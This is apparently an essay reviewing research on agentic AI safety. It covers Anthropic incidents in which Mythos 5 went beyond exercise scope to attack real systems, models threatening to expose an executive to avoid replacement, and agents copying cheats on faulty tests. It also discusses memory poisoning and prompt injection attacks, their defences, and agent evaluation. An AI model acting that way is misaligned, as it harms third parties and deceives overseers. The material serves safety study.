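Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have been partly mistaken, but also reckless, because it hardly checked its assumption. A simple mistake explains Mythos 5's behaviour less well. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown only the tool outputs from the run were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

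A third model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. But when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued, so it may have stopped by luck, and a single good run is weak evidence of a good policy.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise. A policy can therefore be misaligned even while pursuing the task its principals set, if it ignores limits they would insist on. The models were also partly following instructions, since the testers had asked for an attack, though not on these targets. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when a model hasn't been told to conduct a cyberattack.

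### Different models in the same test

Researchers were comparing policies in this way before the incidents. In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave models from several developers access to email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him much more often than others did, though nobody had asked them to. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

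The later Claude models caused a different kind of harm by pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly. To compare policies, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2, a still newer model, breaks out of its sandbox less often.

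Harm has also occurred outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

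### Cheating that depends on the neighbours

Experiments on cheating show how much both the policy and its surroundings matter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. The design and main predictions of each experiment were on record before it began.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass every test. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed that test, or point out that the test was wrong. It cheated if it made its code pass the test anyway. Every agent had the same five tools and up to 20 tool calls.

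In most of the experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. One experiment varied how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Model | Cheated with no cheats in the record | With one accepted cheat | With three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
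| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

When agents had the same tools and could see one cheat that had been accepted, the share that cheated ranged from 58% to 96%. In a similar experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. This is a fairly clean policy swap. It shows that one policy is safer than another, but not that the safer policy is safe, because a model that cheated 3.5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never cheating in 84 runs.

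Two small open models that Vaid tested also copied accepted cheats. They are weaker evidence for the argument because they gave a single reply instead of working in a loop with tools.

A teammate's cheat changes what the model does, even though its parameters stay the same, because a policy acts on what is in memory. The same policy can behave well with one record and badly with another, so a claim that a model is safe is incomplete unless it specifies where the model will work. Vaid notes that another study found Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so even the ranking of developers' models may depend on the setting.

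The cheating agents may have been mistaken about what their principals wanted. Some wrote that past acceptance suggested the approach was allowed. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents with no cheats to copy, adding a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

Vaid also added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, which should have corrected any belief that passing it was the aim. GPT-4.1's rate of copying fell from 86% to 44% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 61% to 32%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%. A misunderstanding could explain much of the copying by the first two models, but it explains Luna's less well. Luna may have used the cheat simply because it worked.

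Adding an AI reviewer did not prevent further cheating. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and showed other agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves.

In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the code was labelled "accepted". Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a bad neighbour doesn't always have an effect.

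### What simulated tests can establish

Test designers choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In Vaid's experiments no honest solution could pass, and in Anthropic's simulated exercise no permitted action could succeed. The results measure how often a model misbehaves in such a situation, not how often it does so in ordinary work. If the situation arose in one job in 10,000, misbehavior rates of 80% and 30% would mean 8 and 3 harmful actions per 100,000 jobs.

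Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have held back if the systems had been real. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so a model's statement that it is in a simulation isn't reliable evidence that it would hold back on real systems. Vaid's experiments are also limited, because most began with a cheat that the experimenter had planted, all of them used programming problems, and the cheating harmed nobody.

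These limits make it hard to estimate how often agents cause harm, but they matter less for the argument about sufficiency, which requires only one example of an unsafe system. The real break-ins provide that example even if all the simulated percentages are wrong.

### Permissions as a reply

A defender of structural conditions can reply that a bad policy can do only what its tools allow. An agent that can't reach the internet can't attack a company over it, no matter which model selects its actions. Anthropic believes the four incidents it investigated would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

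Foster makes this idea precise by defining a safety envelope as a set of acceptable states. A system stays within its envelope if no policy it could generate can lead outside. This condition covers every such policy, so it still holds if the system replaces one policy with another. Checking every possible policy directly may be impossible, so Foster proposes enforcing the limit outside the part of the system that generates policies. A small, trusted mechanism, such as a sandbox or a spending control, would block forbidden actions, and engineers would only have to verify that mechanism.

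This reply refutes the claim that structure can never guarantee any kind of safety. But it doesn't show that the four conditions guarantee safety, because they require tools without limiting what the tools can do. A defender would have to add a condition that limits the tools, and the conditions would then guarantee safety only from the harms those limits block.

Foster also distinguishes capability, what an agent can do, from authority, what its principal has authorised it to do. Suppose a company authorises a travel agent program to spend up to $400 on a flight but gives it a card with a $5,000 limit. The program's capability exceeds its authority by $4,600. If it misuses the card on 10% of trips, the average loss is at most 0.1 × $5,000 = $500 per trip.

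Lowering the card's limit to $400 cuts the maximum average loss per trip to $40. Keeping the old limit but switching to a policy that misuses the card on only 1% of trips cuts it to $50. The two changes have similar effects on the average loss, but only the lower limit still helps if someone later installs a much worse model. With that limit, even a policy that misused the card on every trip could lose no more than $400 each time.

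However, the lower limit does not change the policy. If someone raised the limit by mistake, the maximum average loss would go back to $500. Something similar happened in Anthropic's exercises, where the isolation failed and only the models' own behaviour could prevent harm. The limit also restricts only spending, so the program could still send the traveller's passport details to the wrong company.

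The limits of an agent's authority are often too specific for a permission system to enforce. An assistant may have authority to send email to arrange meetings but not to pass the staff list to a recruiter. Ordinary access controls check whether the assistant may send email, not whether a particular message serves its principal's purpose. A company could block all email, but then the assistant couldn't arrange meetings. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, but even those may be enough to do harm.

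Some safeguards also depend on the policy they are supposed to check. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. By contrast, a block on network connections works the same way whatever the model writes.

Tight restrictions don't stop a system from being agentic, either. Foster points out that every real agent works within limits on its actions, permissions and computing power. Suppose a company runs Mythos 5 as a search agent that can read only one document collection and report to only one person. The agent still runs in a loop, composes its own queries, uses a search tool and keeps a working memory, and the model still chooses each step. It would stop meeting the four conditions only if the restrictions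 removed one of those features, such as the search tool.

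## Failure through corrupted memory

A policy acts on what is in memory, so even a well-aligned policy can cause harm when its memory is false. Suppose an agent sends out a company's invoices. Its policy, π, is to email each invoice to the customer and copy in anyone the user has asked it to include. Memory M holds one such request, to copy in the company's accountant. Memory M′ is identical except that the entry has a stranger's address. With M the agent copies in the accountant, as the user asked, but with M′ it sends every invoice to the stranger. The loop, the tools and the policy are the same in both cases, so the harm comes entirely from the false entry. Correcting the entry would correct the behaviour, whereas a misaligned policy can cause harm even when its memory is accurate.

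*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) uses a similar case to show why storage matters. An incoming email misrepresents where the user wants invoices sent. An agent without long-term memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference could also leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its prompt.

Some companies do use outside bookkeepers, and their agents could hold a memory entry with the same wording as the corrupted one. A policy that sees only the wording has to treat the two cases alike. It could ask the user to confirm an unfamiliar address in both cases, and *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) treats the lack of checking as part of the problem, describing agents that assume their memory is accurate without validating it. But asking about every stored preference would defeat the purpose of storing them.

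### Three stores

False content can sit in three places, and they differ in how long it lasts and whom it affects.

| Store | How long false content lasts | Whom it affects | Do the four conditions require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Until the run ends | The user of that run | Yes |
| Long-term memory | Until someone corrects or deletes it | Usually one user, in many sessions | No |
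| Shared document collection | Until someone removes it | Everyone whose searches return it | No |

State persistence is a condition for being agentic, and it requires only working memory, as the case of ReAct showed. It can also cause failure, because if the system stored a wrong name instead of Gianni Versace's, it would use that name in the second search. The most lasting attacks on a single user need long-term memory, which an agentic system can lack. On Foster's stricter definition, however, every agent has memory that persists across interactions, so every agent is exposed. Mishra and colleagues point out that a poisoned long-term memory can persist after the user logs out and changes devices if the provider stores it on a server. It is also hard to detect, because the false content appears only in one user's sessions.

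A poisoned document collection can mislead even a system that searches once and then answers, but an agent is at greater risk because it searches more often. If each search has a 2% chance of returning a planted passage, the chance that at least one of 20 independent searches returns one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

### False entries that nobody planted

An agent can corrupt its own memory without an attacker. Suppose it is trying to find out who owns a bakery and wrongly guesses that a firm called Easton Group does. It stores the guess and searches for the two names together. The search returns an article about an Easton Group staff party, for which the bakery supplied the cake, and the agent saves the article as support. A week later, the agent retrieves the claim during another task, with the article attached as its source, although the article contains nothing about ownership.

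The software that manages memory can introduce errors. *HaluMem* (2025) tested how memory systems extract and update entries, separately from how they answer questions, and found persistent inaccuracy in extraction and updating. False claims can also survive as a model repeatedly rewrites its memory, which *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias."

Agents also store false accounts of their own failures. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs of an agent that writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. In 16 simulated household tasks, the agent kept writing nearly identical reflections, and none of the 121 mentioned the object the task was about. In one task, it had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator restated the task before every attempt.

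To see whether memory was causing the failures, Dixit and colleagues wiped it before each attempt. The agent then solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try, where it had needed seven and eight attempts with its memory intact. It still failed the other 14 within ten attempts, even without the false reflections, so those tasks were probably too hard for it. The model was GPT-3.5, which is very old, so the study illustrates how the failure works but is weak evidence of how often it happens now.

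A false memory can also override correct information available to the agent. In a case study in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a problem whose answer was 61, the agent answered 122, even though it had identified 61 as correct. Such a failure is due to the policy as well as the memory.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors in stored runs spread to similar later tasks. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an error can remain in memory after the entry that introduced it is deleted. An agent infers a faulty rule from one task and follows it in the next. The record of the second task then contains the faulty actions, and the agent can infer the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the record or the newer rule.

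One study compared agents that stored only records of past runs with agents that also stored rules inferred from those records, using three models on three sets of tasks. Adding the rules lowered the success rate in seven of the nine comparisons, by up to 12.8 percentage points, and raised it in two. Errors in the rules may explain the drops. The rules may also have displaced useful records, since both draw on the same retrieval budget.

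Wang and colleagues' own design keeps the records, writes fresh guidance for each task and then discards that guidance. It did better than storing both records and rules in eight of the nine comparisons, by 2.0 to 23.4 points, and did 2.2 points worse in the other. Discarding the guidance may not explain the whole gain, because the design also learns which kind of guidance suits each task. Errors can still carry over to later tasks through the records.

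### Text that an agent reads as a command

Planted text can change what an agent tries to do as well as what it believes. In prompt injection, a model treats text from an outside source, such as a web page or email, as an instruction even though its principal never gave it.

Foster traces the problem to agents not separating code from data. In ordinary computing, the machine executes code and only processes data, and even a network message that triggers code can usually do no more than select a routine that the receiver installed beforehand. But an agent interprets a web page with the same machinery that it uses to interpret its principal's instructions, so nothing in the agent's structure marks which text may change its goals. Foster calls this "control-data ambiguity". Conventional isolation doesn't detect anything wrong because no program crashes and nobody gains extra privileges.

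The formal model of Mishra and colleagues has the same gap. The user's question and every later observation go into one memory, Mₜ, and the policy uses all of it to choose the next action. The four conditions require information to carry over from step to step, but they don't require the memory to record who supplied it.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* gives the real example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been patched. A specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

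### Planted documents

Mishra and colleagues report that five malicious documents can make a retrieval system give an attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The figure comes from *PoisonedRAG* (2024) and is now mainly of historical interest. They omit that the attack used five texts *per target question*, according to Karunanidhi's *Utility Under Attack* (2026), so controlling the answers to 100 unrelated questions would take about 500 texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that misled systems with a single text per question.

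### Planted long-term memories

Karunanidhi's own experiment used plain false statements that contained no instructions and had not been refined by trial and error. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 120 questions about long chat histories from 15 retrieved entries. Karunanidhi added three false entries per question, about 1.2% of everything stored. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false entries gave the number as 15. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, and a false entry ranked first in the search results for every question. The experiment assumes an attacker who knows roughly what the user will ask.

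*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) studied false memories about the user that reach an assistant through a document. It tested six models available in spring 2026 and measured three stages separately. The table gives three of the models' results on memories meant to influence an agent's actions.

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores the false memory | 91.5% | 6.5% | 67.0% |
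| A later, related request retrieves it | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| The assistant acts on it once retrieved | 79% | 60% | 89% |

An attack succeeds only if it passes all three stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the rates gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 3.7%. Nearly all of its protection came from rarely storing false memories, because it usually acted on the ones it retrieved. Across the six models, the measured full-sequence success rate ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% on related requests but was at most 5.0% on unrelated ones.

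Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated some successful attacks on the assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that the problem exists in real products, but it doesn't estimate a typical success rate, because these attacks had already worked.

In each run, Yang and colleagues planted text in one tool result during the agent's first session and tracked it over many later tasks. The attacker took no further action. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and used one of five long-term memory systems.

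| Memory system | Stored the planted content | Retrieved it, share of later tasks | Acted on it, share of later tasks | Acted on it at least once, share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

All five systems keep information between sessions, but the resulting harm varies a lot. Graphiti nearly always stored the planted content, but its searches returned short facts about how things are related, which often left that content out. An inspector who found long-term memory in the source code would therefore know that this kind of attack was possible but not how likely it was to work.

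In every system, the planted text also spread into new entries, for example when an agent acted on it and then stored a record of the action. When Yang and colleagues refined the planted text for each memory system, the share of affected runs rose to between 30% and 71%.

The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, with planted content influencing at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. This supports a criticism in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which attributes some earlier success rates above 70% partly to idealised test settings. But a low rate per task can add up over a long run. With Memora, the agent acted on the planted content at least once in 45% of runs.

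*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that 55% to 67% of attacks corrupted the agents' behaviour. Memory entries from tools and other agents did more damage than entries typed by the user.

### Screening and warnings

Defences that screen memory entries by their content work better against commands than against false statements. Karunanidhi, who develops a memory product called Aegis, tested its screening software on both. The software caught 83.2% of prompt injections hidden in outside content but none of the 360 false statements. A false statement about playlists looks just like a true one, and a screener could tell them apart only if it already had the correct information.

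Another approach is to warn the model in its prompt not to follow instructions in outside documents to store memories. The most carefully optimised warning that Pulipaka and colleagues tested cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false memories about preferences and beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised the rate to 64.6%. With the same warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of these false memories, even under the adapted attack.

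Labelling outside text as untrusted gave equally uneven results. With labels and a strict reminder, GPT-5.5 stored 4.6% of the false memories, but GPT-5.4 stored 69.6%. A label in the prompt helps only if the model follows it, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity Foster describes. Screening and warnings aren't structural defences, and neither guarantees protection.

### Separating reading from acting

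Privilege separation is a structural defense against prompt injection. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes its simplest form, in which one model reads untrusted text and another selects the actions. The second model sees only placeholders for the text. If asked to send Ana a summary of a web page, it can tell the software to email her the contents of a placeholder without reading them. A command hidden in the page therefore can't change which action the second model selects.

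This guarantee holds as long as the software enforces the separation, but the separation limits what the agent can do. An agent that has to work through a list of requests in an email can't choose its next step without knowing what the list contains. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the separation by letting the reading agent pass short hints to the acting agent. This design stopped the injection attacks in two benchmarks and remained useful. However, outside text could still influence actions through the hints, so the design doesn't provide the same guarantee.

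Separation also does little about false beliefs. Karunanidhi points out that a false statement can cause harm without taking control of the program. If a page gives the wrong price for a hotel room, the acting agent can follow its principal's instructions exactly and still make a bad booking.

A cruder kind of separation cuts the agent off from its long-term memory. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that this blocks attacks by removing recall. The agent also loses every useful memory.

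### Recording where entries came from

A memory system can record the source of each entry and trust some sources more than others. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that an attacker can get a high trust score by sounding confident, so an entry's source is a better guide than its wording.

How the system uses the record matters as much as having it. Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum that includes w_s times the entry's similarity to the query and w_t times the trust in its source. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. All else being equal, an untrusted entry outranks one from the user's conversations if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the product's original weights, this threshold was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false entries' similarity was higher by 0.32, so the defence raised accuracy only from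 30.0% to 31.7%.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. But the new weights excluded nearly everything from untrusted sources. In a separate test with no false entries, where the correct answers came from an untrusted source, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of results that untrusted entries can fill, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this.

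*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses each memory entry's source to control actions instead of rankings. Software outside the model labels each entry with its origin and treats anything derived from an untrusted entry as untrusted too. If an untrusted entry supplies a crucial detail of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, the software blocks the action unless two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user approves that specific action. In the invoice example, the agent could store the stranger's address but couldn't send anything to it without such confirmation or approval. In tests on eight models, no attack succeeded against this design, while up to 68% succeeded against other defences.

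Louck also gives a proof, which makes this the strongest guarantee among the memory defences. A computer checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found none where untrusted content caused a consequential action without approval. A further argument, checked partly by computer and partly by hand, extends the result to larger memories and longer histories. The guarantee depends on correct labels of origin, so it can fail if an attacker takes over a trusted source. It also covers only consequential actions, so a false statement can still bias an ordinary answer.

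*MemLineage* similarly records which entries each new entry derives from, and reports that none of the attacks it tested succeeded. Louck objects that such a record can lose the link to the source when an agent paraphrases a web page in its own note. MemLineage kept that link when an agent summarised an outside document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. The disagreement is therefore about whether software can track every such step, which a limited set of tests can't settle.

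### Restoring a clean memory

Deleting a false entry from an agent's memory may not undo its effects. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on attacks that work through skills, which are reusable procedures that an agent derives from its memories. After researchers deleted the original poisoned records, 80.0% of the attacks still worked.

Deletion can also leave an agent without the information it needs. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had to name a button on a web page and held three false memories about it. Deleting all three didn't restore the right answer, and neither did a full reset, which also removed useful context. Tracing which earlier steps had relied on the false memories and rerunning those steps did restore it.

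Repairs can also damage good entries. In *MemSecBench* (2026), 86.3% of poisoned cases passed a test for removing the harmful content, but only 62.5% passed one for preserving harmless memories. Records of where each entry came from help because they show which entries to remove. On a benchmark made by its own developers, *memorywire* (2026) found that such records and rollback to an earlier state worked best. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, on a scale where doing nothing scores zero.

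Restoring a complete copy of the memory from before the first false entry is guaranteed to remove that entry and everything derived from it. But someone has to know when the corruption began, and the agent loses everything it has learned since. If the source of the false entry is still in the document collection, the agent may read it and store it again. Restoring the memory also doesn't recover invoices the agent has already sent.

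## What evaluation must cover beyond structure

Before buying an agent, a company can commission an architecture review, which inspects the system's code, settings and permissions without running it. For an agent that sends invoices, the reviewer could establish that it can use email, has a long-term memory and ends its loop after at most 20 steps. But someone has to run the agent to learn how it behaves, including how often it emails the wrong person or acts on a false memory.

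An architecture review can also make a part look more useful than it is. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) compared eight versions of a search agent on 5,000 multi-step questions. One version had a router that chose a search method for each query. The router picked keyword search whenever it found a name, and nearly every query contained one, so the agent lost most of the benefit of vector search. Letting the loop run deeper brought no measurable gain either, though the model was small and a stronger one might make better use of a deeper loop. A reviewer who read only the code could easily have counted both features as strengths.

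### Components, trajectories and outcomes

Mishra and colleagues divide evaluation into three layers:

- **Components.** Evaluators test each part alone. They check whether the planner splits a question sensibly, whether the retriever finds the relevant documents and whether tool calls have the right parameters.
- **Trajectories.** Evaluators examine whole runs to see whether the steps build on one another, whether the agent adapts to what its tools return and whether its memory stays consistent.
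- **System outcomes.** Evaluators check whether the system finishes the task and whether its answer is faithful to the documents. They also measure cost and delay.

Good results in one layer don't guarantee good results in another. An agent can have an excellent retriever and make only valid tool calls, yet keep searching for the same thing. It can also reach a right answer through a faulty process. Mishra and colleagues describe a maths agent whose calculation errors cancel out, so it gets full marks on a test of final answers. A plain success rate can also understate an agent's performance, since an agent whose correct code timed out scores zero, the same as one that wrote nonsense.

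Two systems can also get the same score for different reasons. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHop*, gave models 1,011 multiple-choice questions about scientific papers, seven tools, and fixed limits on tokens, turns and tool calls. They split the accuracy score into retrieval, synthesis, tool calls and resource management. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished within one percentage point of each other, but Opus retrieved more and Sonnet was better at combining what it found. A developer would have to work on different things to improve each agent.

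### Two ratios and their judges

For trajectories, Mishra and colleagues propose two measures:

- progress rate = steps that advance the task ÷ all steps
- effective information rate = useful retrieved tokens ÷ all retrieved tokens

Suppose an agent takes 10 steps to find out how the founder of Versus died, and 6 of them advance the task. Its progress rate is 6/10 = 0.6. If it retrieves 8,000 tokens and 1,200 are useful, its effective information rate is 1,200/8,000 = 0.15.

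The numbers are easy to compute but hard to interpret. Mishra and colleagues describe the progress rate as counting steps that "meaningfully advance task completion", but their formula counts "successful" steps. A search that runs without an error and returns nothing relevant is arguably successful, but it doesn't advance the task. If 9 of the 10 steps ran without errors, the rate could be 0.9 if success means running without errors, or 0.6 if it means advancing the task. The rate also depends on what counts as a step. If the agent had sent its four wasted searches as one batch, it would score 6/7, or about 0.86, instead of 0.6.

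The effective information rate rewards an agent for fetching little. An agent that retrieved one short passage naming Gianni Versace and then stopped could score 1.0 without being able to answer the question. Evaluators also need to report how much of the necessary evidence the agent found. Neither ratio measures harm, so an agent that took a forbidden shortcut could have a perfect progress rate.

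Someone also has to judge which steps and tokens were useful. A search that rules out one possible owner of a company may have been sensible at the time, even if it looks wasted to a judge who counts only passages that appear in the answer. People can do this, but slowly. Model judges are cheaper, but Mishra and colleagues warn that they are sensitive to the order of material in the prompt and favour text that resembles their own. Scores can also shift when evaluators replace the judge with a newer model.

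*AgentSim* (2026) describes a compromise in which several models assess each step and people review the steps where the models disagree. Suppose three models each make the wrong yes-or-no call on 10% of steps, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong on only 0.1³ = 0.1% of steps. But if a shared bias makes them all misjudge the same 5% of steps, they agree on those steps and no person reviews them. Evaluators can check for this by also having people review a random sample of the steps where the models agree.

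### Why one success is weak evidence

An agent that is right 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so a report that an agent "can do" a task may describe one that usually fails. A single failure in eight tries is normal for quite a good agent, since one that is right 90% of the time succeeds in all eight with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

The right measure of success depends on the job. If a proof checker can pick out the one valid proof among ten attempts, the right measure is the chance of at least one success, which benchmarks often report as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. But if an agent sends an invoice on every attempt, the customer needs every invoice to be right, so the measure should be the chance that all attempts succeed. Ali and colleagues point to τ-bench, which tests agents that deal with users under a company's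 rules, as a benchmark that also reports this stricter measure.

Demonstrations are especially weak evidence if the vendor can choose which run to show. On one attempt fixed in advance, an agent with a 90% success rate is nine times as likely to succeed as an agent with a 10% success rate. If the vendor can make ten attempts and show the best, the stronger agent will almost always succeed at least once and the weaker one will 65% of the time, so the stronger agent is only about 1.5 times as likely to produce a good demonstration.

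These calculations assume that tries are independent and have the same chance of success, which is often not true. Suppose an agent is always right on nine tasks out of ten and always wrong on the tenth. Its average is 90%, but it succeeds in all of eight tries on 90% of tasks, not the 43% calculated by assuming independence. An agent that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others succeeds at least once in ten tries on only 10% of tasks. Evaluators should therefore repeat each task several times and report results for each task instead of one overall average.

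Repeating a task under identical conditions may also miss failures that appear only when conditions change. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) defines reliability as consistent performance over time and under varying conditions. For a search agent, evaluators could reword the question, make a tool fail or rerun the task after the documents have changed.

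### Whether an answer depended on the evidence

Tang and colleagues point out that a search agent's correct answer may come from what the agent found or from the model's training. A citation doesn't show which, because a model can answer from its training and then find a source for the answer. To credit the evidence, Tang and colleagues require that the model be unable to answer correctly without it and that supplying it change the answer.

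CounterMem, a test by Baklanov, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), keeps the system the same and either removes the retrieved evidence or replaces it with evidence that contradicts it. For example, if the question is where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made, the true documents support the answer "Germany" and the altered ones support "Austria".

| Answer without documents | With true documents | With altered documents | Likely explanation |
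|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or none | Germany | Austria | The answer depends on the documents |
| Germany | Germany | Germany | The model answers from its training |
| Germany | Germany | Austria | The model knows the answer but defers to the documents |
| Wrong or none | Wrong or none | Wrong or none | The model ignores or misreads the documents |

Evaluators have to run each condition more than once, because a model's answer can change between runs even when the documents stay the same. If 20% of answers change on a plain rerun, the same rate of change after removing a document is no evidence that the document mattered.

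It is also unclear which result a developer should want. Mishra and colleagues define faithfulness as sticking to the retrieved text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. That is right for a company's own price list, which the company knows better than the model does. But planted documents can easily mislead an agent that always answers "Austria" in the third condition. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that an agent resists false evidence, and may suggest that it doesn't.

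This test has several variations. *RePCS* (2025) compares what a model produces from the question alone with what it produces from the question and documents, which requires no access to the model's internals. *CUE-R* removes, replaces or duplicates one piece of evidence at a time, but only for systems that answer in a single pass. An agent is harder to test this way because, when a document is missing, it may search again and find the same fact elsewhere, so evaluators would have to remove every copy of that fact.

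In multi-step runs, it can also be hard to tell which step caused a wrong answer. The record of a run may show a suspicious search, but the agent might have failed even without it. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes a benchmark that plants a known fault at a chosen step and then lets the run continue, so evaluators can check whether a method for diagnosing failures identifies that step.

### Isolating the steps of a question

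*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) builds 1,305 questions from smaller ones with known answers. One question is which theological outlook goes with the kind of church that existed in Amherst, Victoria, by 1857. An agent first has to learn that the church was Wesleyan and then that the Wesleyan tradition is associated with Arminianism. If it fails, evaluators can ask it the smaller questions to see how far it gets.

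Each question had to pass three checks. A model had to fail without any documents, succeed with all of them, and fail if any one was missing. These checks prevent an agent from skipping a step, but they depend on the model used for checking, GPT-4o mini by default. A stronger model might already know some of the answers.

The hardest questions are chains of four steps, where each search depends on the previous answer. GPT-5 gave the exact expected answer to 19 of only 84 such questions (22.6%), one more than the smaller o4-mini. Changing the scoring method made a much larger difference. A model judge, which could accept different wording, marked 39.3% of GPT-5's answers right.

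| Model | Exactly right on four-step chains | Average steps when right | Average steps when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.6% | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.3% | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8% | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Successful runs took about four steps, matching the structure of the question. Failed runs were longer for eight of the 13 models, including GPT-5, and shorter for the other five. A developer might therefore need to teach one agent to stop sooner and another to continue. But some of these averages come from only a few correct answers, and it's impossible to tell from step counts alone whether a long run caused the failure or a hard question caused the long run.

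The paper attributes GPT-4o's poor results to requesting only one or two documents per search, while GPT-5 usually requested three to five. But Grok-3 requested about five and also got only 4.8% of the four-step chains exactly right. Requesting too few documents may be part of the explanation, but testing this properly would require changing the number of documents while keeping the model the same.

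### Isolating the search policy

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes that kind of controlled comparison for search engines. Its 830 hard questions normally require long searches of the live web, where pages change and the search engine's workings are hidden. The benchmark replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, and people verified which ones contain the evidence for each question. Evaluators can then change either the model or the search engine while keeping the other fixed, or skip the search and give the model all the evidence.

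| Model | Keyword search | Vector search | All the evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% right | 35.4% right | 93.5% right |
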